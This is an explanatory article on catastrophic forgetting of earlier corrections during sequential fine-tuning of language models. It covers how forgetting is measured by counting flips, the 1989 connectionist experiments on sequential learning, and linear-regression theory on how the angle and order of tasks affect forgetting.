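# Catastrophic forgetting of earlier corrections during sequential fine-tuning

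## Corrections, sequential fine-tuning and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a large and rapid loss of a neural network's earlier learned behavior, caused by later training. Researchers described it in 1989 in small networks learning sums. It matters for today's language models because developers train them in many rounds, some of them only to remove faults. A correction is a change in behavior that a developer trains into a model to remove an observed fault, such as a wrong answer or compliance with a harmful request. Sequential fine-tuning means training the same model in successive rounds, each on new data and each starting from the model the previous round produced. Experiments are needed to determine how much of an early correction survives later rounds with other aims, and whether larger models lose less.

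### Training and retraining a language model

A language model uses its weights, usually billions of numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Training repeats a procedure called a gradient step, in which the software measures the model's error on a small batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. Each step is based only on its own batch, but the same weights produce all of the model's answers, so a step that improves one answer can make another worse.

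In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more targeted dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given target answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored with a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

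Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is attractive mostly because it uses fewer computing resources, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a quantized variant as a way to save memory. Training fewer numbers doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model of 205 million weights on general web text and then trained it on mathematics. The model learned less of the mathematics with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, and forgot more of the general text.

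Models are normally fine-tuned in successive rounds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the stages after pretraining one at a time, from instruction tuning to reward models and reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between such training and tests until the results meet their specifications. A model may therefore have gone through several rounds before the first user complains.

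### One repair after another

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example of a newer Qwen model failing a school arithmetic problem that its predecessor solved. In the problem, Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The correct answer is $7,425, but the newer model answered $2,925, which is the total if only one weekday is counted instead of five.

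Suppose a developer finds a model making this mistake. In round 1, the developer fine-tunes the model on correct solutions to a few hundred problems in which something recurs every weekday, then tests it on 100 new problems of the same type. It gets 95 right. A month later, users report that the model helps people write threatening letters. In round 2, the developer fine-tunes it on examples of polite refusal, checks that it now refuses, and releases it. The round 2 data has nothing to do with weekdays, and the developer can only find out whether the first correction still holds by rerunning the 100 arithmetic problems. If the model still gets 76 of the original 95 right, its retention, the share of previously correct cases it still gets right, is 80%.

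Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, made repairs about as narrow as the weekday one. They built five sets of grade-school mathematics problems, with one shared pattern of reasoning per set, and trained only the small part of the network they had linked to the errors. Across all their repairs, in mathematics and medicine, the models kept on average 99.4% of their earlier overall performance on eight benchmarks that the repairs did not target. That figure measures how a repair affects other abilities and doesn't show whether the repair itself lasts through the next round of fine-tuning.

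A loss too small to notice in any single round can determine whether a developer who corrects failures one at a time makes lasting progress. Suppose that each round adds one correction and that each earlier correction has a 95% chance of surviving the round. The expected number of working corrections is then 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, which never exceeds 20. After 100 rounds, the developer has made 100 corrections, and about 20 still work. With a 99% survival rate, about 63 would. This calculation assumes a constant rate of loss, but real losses may level off or bunch together.

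The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier rounds into the training data of a later one. In general, the developer minimizes the error on the new data plus λ times the error on the old data, where λ sets how heavily the old data count. Marek and colleagues tested replay in a tiny language model of 2 million weights that learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new task. With replay, the forgetting disappeared. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, had the copy generate examples of the old tasks, and trained on those alongside the new ones, so they didn't have to store any old examples.

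Developers use replay on full-sized models too. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data and text the model had generated. Replay should be easier in one respect for a specific correction, because the developer usually still has the examples from the earlier round. But the replay set grows with every repair, and text sampled at random from a model may rarely cover the narrow situation a given repair addressed.

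### Lost corrections, lost skills and lost knowledge

Researchers use "forgetting" for several kinds of loss, which can occur separately. A model may lose a specific correction, as when a corrected error about weekdays returns. It may lose a general skill, such as following instructions or reasoning in languages other than English. It may also lose knowledge from pretraining, such as the name of a president or the syntax of a programming library.

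Most published studies of forgetting measure lost skills and knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models tested, under 14 headings. Nine of the 13 tested factual knowledge, and two tested the model's willingness to answer. None of the headings is the survival of earlier corrections, but this partly reflects how the table was drawn up, since a study of corrections would have had no heading of its own.

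Fine-tuning can also weaken one of a model's abilities while leaving others intact. After Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Checking only the knowledge test would have missed this loss.

Results about how models forget knowledge may therefore not apply to corrections. A well-known fact appears many times in pretraining, in many wordings, while a correction may rest on a few hundred examples that appeared once, late in training, and conflicted with the model's earlier behavior. Corrections might be more fragile as a result, but this is a guess until someone measures them directly.

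Marek and colleagues define forgetting more broadly, as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This definition is useful for training, because holding old outputs fixed protects whatever was good in them. But it is too broad as a measure of harm, since some changed outputs are improvements.

### Counting flips

Researchers usually check for forgetting by comparing a model's average test score before and after a round of training. This average can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and later training causes it to get 20 of those wrong but corrects the 20 it had missed. Its score is still 80%. Detecting these changes requires counting flips, which are individual test cases whose result changes between two versions of a model.

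In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) base their measure on this count. They sort every case by whether the answer was right before training and whether it was right after. In the example, the four groups are as follows.

| Before | After | Name in Harmon and colleagues | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | retention | 60 |
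| right | wrong | forgetting | 20 |
| wrong | right | backward transfer | 20 |
| wrong | wrong | non-acquisition | 0 |

Forgetting, F, is the number of answers that flip from right to wrong divided by the total number of test cases. Backward transfer, BT, is the number that flip from wrong to right divided by the same total. Both are 20% here, so the change in average accuracy, BT minus F, is zero. Harmon and colleagues count this way because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. This reason is stronger for corrections, since somebody asked for each of them.

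Sheng and Lu count the same flips from right to wrong but divide by the number of cases that were right before, which gives 20 out of 80, or 25%. Retention, as in the weekday example, is the complement of their figure, 75%, whereas the 60 cases in the table are a share of the whole test. F is also a share of the whole test, so if the old model got only a tenth of the questions right, F cannot exceed 10% even if the new model gets all of those wrong.

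Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while results on many individual questions change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference was larger than run-to-run variation would explain. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with results improving on 306 questions and getting worse on 254. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, counts of up to 299 losses were within the range expected by chance. But the shuffle relabeled each question's ten answers as a block, which can reverse the direction of a change but not reduce its size. It is therefore more a test of the balance between gains and losses than of whether results on individual questions changed at all.

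A better reason for caution is that Sheng and Lu list different internal layer widths for the two Qwen models, so the newer one is not simply the older one after more training. The comparison is good evidence about averages but weak evidence about forgetting in the strict sense.

### Allowing for guesses and noise

On multiple-choice tests, some answers change from right to wrong by chance. If two programs answer yes-or-no questions at random, the first will be right and the second wrong on about a quarter of them. This would be measured as 25% forgetting, even though there was no knowledge to lose.

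Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this luck. They assume that on a question with k options the model either has the answer or picks an option at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times out of k, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be one lucky right one. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a) / (k − 1). A flip from right to wrong by pure chance takes a lucky answer before training and a wrong one after it. Writing a₁ for accuracy before and a₂ for accuracy after, and treating the two events as independent, they get:

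chance forgetting = (1 − a₁) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

The adjusted measure is F minus this amount, or zero if the result would be negative. Backward transfer is adjusted the same way, and its chance share is the same number.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and no wrong answer turns right. F is then 10 points. The chance share is (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper's own text gives "about 6%" for this fall in accuracy, but its formula yields 8.)

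The figure of 8 depends on the assumption of independence. If the model still guesses at the same questions afterward but picks afresh each time, three quarters of its 6.7 points of lucky answers would go wrong, leaving only 5 points of forgetting. If it repeats its old guesses, which seems likely after a light round of training, chance changes no answers and the full 10 points stand. The absence of gains in the example suggests repeated guesses, because fresh ones would also have corrected a few wrong answers. Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter count, restricted to answers that came out the same way in two separate runs, and found that the two agreed closely. This agreement supports the broad pattern more than the exact size of any one figure.

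Tests of corrections often require the model to produce a number or decline a request, so it can't guess from a list of options, but results still vary from run to run. Cacioli compared single runs with repeated runs for a pair of Llama models. Of the 329 questions that looked changed in a single run, 83 had not reliably changed. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A developer who reruns an old test only once will therefore mistake some random variation for breakage and miss some real breakages.

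A change in answer format can also look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code would answer a factual question and then continue into a program, or put the answer inside one, and the scoring software marked the response wrong. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples of the expected format. They therefore note that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still in the model. One older way to check for remaining knowledge is to measure savings, or how much faster the model relearns the lost behavior than it first learned it.

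## Simulations with small networks since 1989

The savings test entered the study of neural networks through a dispute among psychologists. In the 1980s, some of them used small networks, which they called connectionist models, to imitate human memory and reading. They normally trained a network on all its material at once, in random order. But people learn many things one after another. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks: The Sequential Learning Problem* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen tested whether a network could do the same.

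### Ones, then twos

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned to add single digits. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt it and describe its parts in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, each holding a number called its activation. Every unit fed every unit in the next layer, through a total of 2,600 connections, each with its own weight. Twelve input units stood for each digit of the problem and four for the operation. A digit switched on three neighboring units out of its twelve, so 3 and 4 had two units in common, and 3 and 5 had one. The output units used the same code for the answer. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network by backpropagation, the method also used to compute gradients in language models, which works backward from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed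 to it.

McCloskey and Cohen scored the network by comparing its output, a pattern of activations, with the ideal pattern for every possible answer. They counted a response as right if the correct answer's pattern was the closest match.

They first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. After about 35 passes through the list, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts and kept testing the ones without training on them. The score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after a second. In the usual account, it was down to 20% by the fifth pass, 1% by the tenth, and zero by the fifteenth.

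The same network learned all the sums of the digits 1 to 9 when it got them in random order, so lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting. The two lists also don't contradict each other. Some set of weights could handle both, but training on the twos alone moved the network's weights away from it.

The zero is puzzling because two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belong to both lists. The network kept practicing them during the second round and should have got them right in the end. Judging by the percentages, McCloskey and Cohen seem to have left these two sums out of the count. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg, the scores are averages over two runs. Without the shared sums, two runs of 15 sums give 30 answers, and 57%, 30% and 20% correspond to 17, 9 and 6 right answers out of 30. With them, two runs of 17 give 34 answers, and none of the three percentages matches a whole number out of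 34. The 1% fits neither total, since one right answer would be about 3%, so it is safer to read it as "almost none".

Hetherington and Seidenberg avoided the double listing by putting each sum in only one list, which left 16 ones and 16 twos. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. So the collapse did not depend on the double listing. In their version it was slightly less than total, as the network still got two of the 16 ones right after 40 passes through the twos.

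### Word pairs and recognition memory

Psychologists already had a human benchmark for this kind of forgetting. Barnes and Underwood (1959) had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then learn a new adjective for each syllable. People's recall of the first adjectives declined gradually as they practiced the second list.

McCloskey and Cohen set a network the same task, with an extra input pattern to indicate which list was being tested. The network learned every pair when it was trained on both lists together, but when it was trained on one and then the other, it lost almost all of the first list. People had still remembered about half of that list after the same amount of practice. When tested for an old adjective, the network tended to produce the new one. McCloskey and Cohen then varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate,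 trained the network on the first list for longer, froze some of the weights and changed the target values, but none of these changes reduced the interference enough to satisfy them.

The word lists are a harder case than the sums because the second list pairs old questions with new answers. A developer faces roughly the same problem after correcting a model's response to one kind of request and later training a different response to a very similar one. The forgetting in the arithmetic case is more worrying because the second round of training contained nothing that conflicted with the first.

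Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested forgetting on a third task, recognizing whether an item has come up before. The networks were encoders, which learn to reproduce their input pattern as output, so a well-reproduced pattern counts as familiar. Ratcliff trained them on items in sequence and then tested what they retained. They rapidly lost items they had learned well, and a single trial with new material noticeably damaged retention. Extra hidden units did not help. In the larger networks, items trained in groups were retained better than items trained singly, though the losses were still large.

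Ratcliff also found that more learning often made the networks worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones, whereas people get better at this with practice. One plausible reason is that a network trained to copy many patterns becomes good at copying in general, so new patterns also seem familiar.

### Overlapping representations

Researchers soon agreed that these networks forget because they store everything in a single set of weights. Ans, Rousset and colleagues (2004), in *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks*, trace the networks' strength to the same cause. Because every example shapes the same weights, a network can respond sensibly to inputs it wasn't trained on, but learning a new set of items modifies most of the weights that the old items depended on. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, contrasts this with a lookup table, where each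 entry has its own slot. Adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but the table has no output for an input that isn't in it.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, measured how much a network's internal representations of two inputs overlap. The internal representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces in the network's hidden units. French defined the overlap of two representations as the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit, averaged over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. French claimed that interference between two inputs is directly proportional to this overlap.

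When a network trained by backpropagation learns a new item, the weights on a hidden unit's connections hardly change if the unit is nearly inactive. An old item that relies on that unit is then fairly safe. Learning the new item damages the old one where the same units are highly active for both.

French tested the idea with a procedure called activation sharpening. On each training pass, the software picks the k most active hidden units and nudges them toward 1, while it nudges all the others toward 0:

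chosen units: new activation = A + α(1 − A)

other units: new activation = A − αA

With α set to 0.2, as in the experiments, a chosen unit's activation rises from 0.6 to 0.68, and an unchosen unit's activation drops from 0.3 to 0.24. The software then adjusts the incoming weights to make the change last. After many passes, each item strongly activates only a few units.

French's test resembles a single correction. French trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, then taught it one more. The network then almost always failed badly on whichever of the original eleven French tested. The table gives the average number of training cycles the network needed to relearn the old association, over twenty runs.

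| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the slower averages may be too low. Sharpening two units gave the best result, which fits French's tentative rule of thumb of sharpening just enough units for every item to have its own combination. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to choose one unit, too few for eleven associations, but 28 ways to choose two.

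Across these conditions, relearning took longer when measured overlap was higher, which is decent support for French's account. It is not proof, because sharpening also adjusts the weights an extra time on every pass, and that alone could affect relearning. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, French reported that sharpening failed on large data sets because the network soon runs out of patterns confined to a few units.

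The same summary adds that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large error on the new material. This is a problem for corrections, because a developer makes one when the model's current output is wrong, so the first gradient steps of a new correction will tend to be large.

French expected any reduction in overlap to reduce the network's ability to generalize somewhat. Lewandowsky, another speaker at the workshop, found that this depended on the method. Techniques such as sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization, but designs that gave each hidden unit its own fixed region of the input did harm it.

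### Lost sums that came back quickly

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that performance on the ones collapsed but doubted that the network had unlearned them. They adapted the savings test, which Ebbinghaus had introduced for human memory in 1885, to compare relearning with learning new material. They trained a network on the ones for 40 passes, then on the twos for 40, and then on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. If the network had retained nothing of the ones, it should have taken equally long to learn both lists.

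Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that learned both lists from scratch showed no significant difference between them, so the ones were not simply easier. When Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained on the ones alone, the score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five.

That fast recovery overstates how much the network had retained of the ones. During the first five passes of joint training, it did about as well on the threes, which were new to it, as on the ones. Much of the recovery may therefore come from having learned addition of any kind. The smaller gap that later opened between the two sets reflects memory of the ones in particular.

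They found a similar recovery in a model of reading aloud, trained to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. TINT follows the usual pronunciation rule, while PINT is spelled similarly but is an exception. Twenty extra trials on PINT made the model's pronunciation of TINT worse, and two further trials on TINT brought the error on that word below its starting level. Of all the early simulations, this one is the closest to a correction causing damage in a model that had already learned a great deal.

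Later simulations showed little or no savings in some cases, so developers can't count on fast relearning. Fast relearning also does little for users, who get the wrong answer until somebody notices the error and retrains the model.

### Schedules, earlier knowledge and learning rules

Hetherington and Seidenberg's larger objection was to the training schedule, which taught all the ones, then all the twos, and never went back. Schools introduce harder sums gradually and have children keep practicing the easy ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore ran a version of the simulation in five stages of ten passes each. The network began with the ones, and each later stage added a new list while the older lists appeared less often. The fifth stage did not include the ones.

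Each new list briefly lowered performance on the ones, and the dips tended to shrink. After the ones had dropped out of training and the network had made another 35 passes, or 2,730 trials, on other sums, it still got 11.8 of 13 ones right, about 91%. With strict blocks, five passes had cut the score to about 18%.

This is a strong criticism of a theory of childhood learning, but it offers less reassurance about language models. A developer who fine-tunes on one fault and then only on the next is following McCloskey and Cohen's schedule, which Hetherington and Seidenberg called unrealistic. The finding that a period of mixing can protect old material for some time afterwards still applies, so a developer might not need to replay every old correction in every round. However, results from 13 sums can't show how long the protection would last in a larger model.

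In *Catastrophic Interference Is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks* (1993), Hetherington and McRae pointed out that people never start a task with random weights. They trained networks on a broad random sample from a domain with a lot of internal regularity, such as English words, before giving them new items in sequence. The catastrophic interference disappeared. In his workshop summary, French attributes this to reduced overlap, because prior knowledge caused the network to encode new items in more separate patterns than an untrained network would.

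Every modern language model is pretrained on a vast scale, so this early result is the one most obviously relevant to them. There are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, and on that measure a network that gives a wrong answer but recovers after one pass does nearly as well as one that never lost the answer. Second, the protection came from new items fitting the regularities the network had already learned. Many corrections don't fit, because they are needed where what the model learned leads it to count one weekday instead of five, or to help with a threatening letter. These simulations left open whether pretraining protects such exceptions as well as it protects typical cases.

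In 1990, Kortge argued that backpropagation causes interference because it changes too many units besides those responsible for an error. Kortge proposed a different learning rule for networks trained to reproduce their input. It subtracted the network's output from the input to find what was new about an item, and concentrated the weight changes there. This reduced interference, but the rule can't be used for most tasks, such as addition, because their targets differ from their inputs.

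Replay was the remedy that lasted, and a version that needed no stored examples soon followed. Robins (1995) fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs, called pseudopatterns, into the next round of training. The pairs roughly preserve what the network computes even when the original data are gone. French extended the method to pairs of networks, as did Ans and colleagues, with one network storing old learning and generating pseudopatterns while the other learns. The frozen copy that Marek and colleagues used in 2026 to generate old tasks for a small language model works on the same principle.

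### From toy problems to deep networks

Hetherington and Seidenberg described their own simulations and McCloskey and Cohen's as single points in a very large space of possible networks and training schedules, and they doubted that toy problems could reveal general principles.

An unrealistically simple network can still disprove a general claim. McCloskey and Cohen's network proves that a later round of training can wipe out an earlier one even when the two are compatible and the network has room for both. The savings test proves that a collapse in test scores doesn't always mean complete erasure.

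Small-network simulations don't give a single forgetting rate that can be applied to a model with billions of weights, since the same network kept about 18% of the ones under one schedule and 91% under another. The adding network also began with random weights and knew only the ones, whereas a correction to a language model is a small change on top of vast prior learning. Size alone made little difference within the range people could test in 1989, when Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. That range is far too narrow to support conclusions about modern models, which differ from the old networks in both pretraining and size.

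Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in deep networks, which have many layers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on one task and then another. One pair of tasks used the same handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged, another used product reviews from two categories, and a third went from digits to reviews. They compared several types of hidden unit, with and without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Dropout gave the best compromise between learning the new task and keeping the old one. The ranking of the unit types changed between pairs of tasks, so a single pair is not enough to draw conclusions about forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 survey, still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking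 the ability to learn continually.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for forgetting within a single training run, with no change of task. They trained image classifiers on all the data in random order and checked each training image every time it came up. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network misclassified an image it had classified correctly the time before.

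The counts varied enormously between images. About 92% of the handwritten digits in one standard collection never suffered a forgetting event once the network had learned them, compared with about 31% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The images the network repeatedly forgot were often unusual or wrongly labeled, and deliberately adding wrong labels produced more forgetting. Training on such an image moves the weights in a direction that most of the other data oppose. A correction that goes against a model's usual behavior has a similar effect, but sequential fine-tuning usually doesn't repeat the correction, whereas ordinary training returns to the image on the next pass.

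## Mathematical analysis of why a new correction can undo an old one

A correction changes weights that the model also uses for other answers, and for simple models mathematicians can calculate exactly how much those answers change. The clearest results are for a linear model, which has no hidden units. With two weights, its output w·x is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second input number.

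Suppose a developer makes two corrections to such a model. Correction 1 sets the output for x₁ = (1, 0) to 1. Correction 2 sets the output for x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) to 0. The weights w = (1, −0.75) satisfy both, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Whether training finds these weights depends on what it retains from the first correction while making the second.

### Keeping every solution or only one

One kind of learner keeps the version space, which is the set of all hypotheses that agree with every example so far. Here, each hypothesis is a setting of the two weights. Before any training, the set contains every pair of numbers. Correction 1 removes all pairs except those whose first weight is 1, which form a line. Correction 2 removes every point on that line except (1, −0.75). After correction 1, every remaining setting satisfies it, and new examples can only remove settings, so no later correction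 can undo it. If two corrections contradict each other, the set becomes empty, which reveals the conflict immediately.

Gradient training keeps one set of weights and adjusts it to fit the newest example. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on the known result that, when a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point.

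Starting from (0, 0), the nearest solution to correction 1 is (1, 0). The output on x₂ is then 0.6 and should be 0. The smallest change that fixes it subtracts 0.6 times x₂ from the weights:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The output on x₂ is now 0, but the output on x₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The training software computed the change from the second example alone, so nothing kept the output on x₁ at 1.

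Lowering the second weight by 0.75 and leaving the first alone would have satisfied both corrections. That moves the weights a distance of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for the smallest change that satisfies correction 2 alone. Gradient descent on correction 2 can't make this change, because each of its steps on a linear model is a multiple of x₂.

Whether the fall to 0.64 breaks the correction depends on the test. If the software reads any output above 0.5 as "yes", the answer is still "yes", but another drop of the same size would flip it.

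### How far an old output moves

The same calculation works approximately for any model trained by gradient descent. Write f(x) for the output on input x, and ∇f(x) for its gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the output rises as each weight increases. A gradient step on a new example changes the weights by

change in weights = −η × s × ∇f(new)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and s is the rate at which the error rises with the output. If the step is small, the output on any input changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this change in weights. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Let K(a, b) stand for the inner product of ∇f(a) and ∇f(b). Then:

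change on old input ≈ −η × s × K(old, new)

change on new input ≈ −η × s × K(new, new)

Dividing one by the other gives the first-order rule:

change on old input ≈ change on new input × K(old, new) / K(new, new)

In a linear model the gradient for an input is the input itself, and the rule is exact. Here K(x₁, x₂) = 0.6 and K(x₂, x₂) = 1. Correction 2 changes the output on x₂ by −0.6, so it changes the output on x₁ by 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36.

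The rule does not depend on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate about doubles the number of steps needed to make the same correction, and to a first approximation the old output moves just as far. Stopping early reduces the change to the old output, but it also reduces the new correction by the same proportion.

By the same rule, a new correction does not change the old output if K(old, new) is zero, and it improves the old output if that output was too high and the correction lowers it. When the developer trains only a network's last layer, the gradient is the pattern of activations feeding that layer, so K is closely related to the representational overlap that French measured.

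*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) derives the rule for language models. Here the outputs are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, with one for every vocabulary entry at every position in the answer. K is therefore a table instead of a single number. For an answer of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 500,000 rows, and each row needs its own pass of backpropagation. Jin and Ren consider this much computation prohibitive when most of the model is being trained. They trained a much smaller substitute for K, which predicted forgetting reasonably well in BART0 but failed in FLAN-T5, where they had also seen output changes carry over from one example to another. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining damage than for predicting it with little computation.

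### The angle between two corrections

Repeating the two corrections in turn gradually repairs the damage. If the developer repeats correction 1, the weights become (1, −0.48). Repeating correction 2 then gives about (0.87, −0.65). The error on x₁ after each round of correction 2 falls from 0.36 to 0.13 to 0.05. The weights approach (1, −0.75), even though no single step uses both examples.

Each cycle multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of 0.6, and 0.6 is the cosine of the 53-degree angle between the two inputs. Evron and colleagues generalized this picture to tasks with many examples each. Their 2022 results depend on the following assumptions:

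- The model is linear, starts with all its weights at zero, and has more weights than any one task has independent examples.
- Some single setting of the weights, of length at most 1, fits every task exactly.
- The inputs are scaled so that no task's data can stretch a vector of weights.
- Training on each task continues until the model fits it exactly, with no access to the other tasks.

They define forgetting after k rounds as the final model's squared error, averaged over the tasks seen so far. Under these assumptions it lies between 0 and 1.

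For two tasks trained once each, they prove that forgetting is zero for every choice of targets only if all the angles between the tasks are 0 or 90 degrees. When each task is a single example, inputs at 90 degrees have a K of zero. Inputs at 0 degrees point the same way, so if one setting of the weights fits both, the second correction has nothing left to change. The worst angle is 45 degrees, where forgetting can reach 1/8. If the two tasks keep alternating, worst-case forgetting after k rounds falls to roughly 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e is about 2.718. After 100 rounds, this is about 0.002.

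These results suggest that very similar tasks do each other little harm at first, but this depends on the solution having a length of at most 1. Suppose x₁ and x₂ had a cosine of 0.99 and still needed outputs of 1 and 0. The joint solution would be about (1, −7), far outside the limit. Correction 2 would lower the output on x₁ from 1 to 0.02, and the developer would need to alternate between the corrections for about 35 cycles to get the error below 0.5. Developers face such pairs when a harmful request and a harmless one use nearly the same words but need different responses.

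The order of tasks matters as much as the angles. Evron and colleagues prove that if each task comes up once, in the most damaging order, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the sequence gets longer. Their construction makes each task very similar to the one before it. The two-weight model shows how a series of small changes between compatible corrections can do more damage than one large change. Suppose that after correction 1 the developer makes nine more, turning the input 10 degrees further from x₁ each time until it reaches (0, 1), and that (1, −0.75) satisfies all of them. The output on x₁ ends at about 0.35. If the developer had gone straight from x₁ to (0, 1), the output would have stayed at 1, because those inputs are at right angles.

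Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle prevents this. For a cycle of T tasks trained for k rounds, with T at least 3 and k greater than T², worst-case forgetting is at least T²/(24ek) and at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k). Here d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent examples in any task. These limits all shrink toward zero as k grows, but the upper ones do so slowly. With ten tasks, T²/√k doesn't fall below 0.01 until after 100 million rounds.

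### Corrections in random order

Training on tasks in random order gives better guarantees. In 2022, Evron and colleagues proved that if each round picks one of the T tasks at random, expected forgetting after k rounds is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent examples per task. For a model with a billion weights and small tasks, this limit stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about nine billion rounds.

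*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) later removed the dependence on the number of weights. It proved that fitting a whole task is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual batch-by-batch training method, on a modified error function. Results about the final weights of stochastic gradient descent therefore also apply to sequences of tasks. The paper obtained a limit proportional to 1/k^(1/4), along with others that depend on the number of weights or tasks. It also proved a limit of the same form for going through a list of tasks once in random order, so random ordering can prevent catastrophic forgetting even if no task is repeated.

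When each task is a single example, the training procedure is identical to a method for solving linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. The method takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, April 2026) improved the convergence rate for randomly chosen equations to 1/k^(3/4), where k is the number of steps. Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached 1/k, the best possible rate. Google's Gemini Deep Think found a connection to another branch of mathematics but did not complete the argument, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then produced the proof.

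| Date | Limit on expected error, random order | Value at k = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | (d − r)/k | 100,000 for a billion weights |
| 2025 | 1/k^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| April 2026 | 1/k^(3/4) | 0.001 |
| June 2026 | 1/k | 0.0001 |

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof with an explicit constant. They draw each task independently from one fixed distribution and again assume that a single setting of the weights, w*, fits all of them. For linear regression starting from zero, expected forgetting after k tasks is at most

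10 × R² × ‖w*‖² / k

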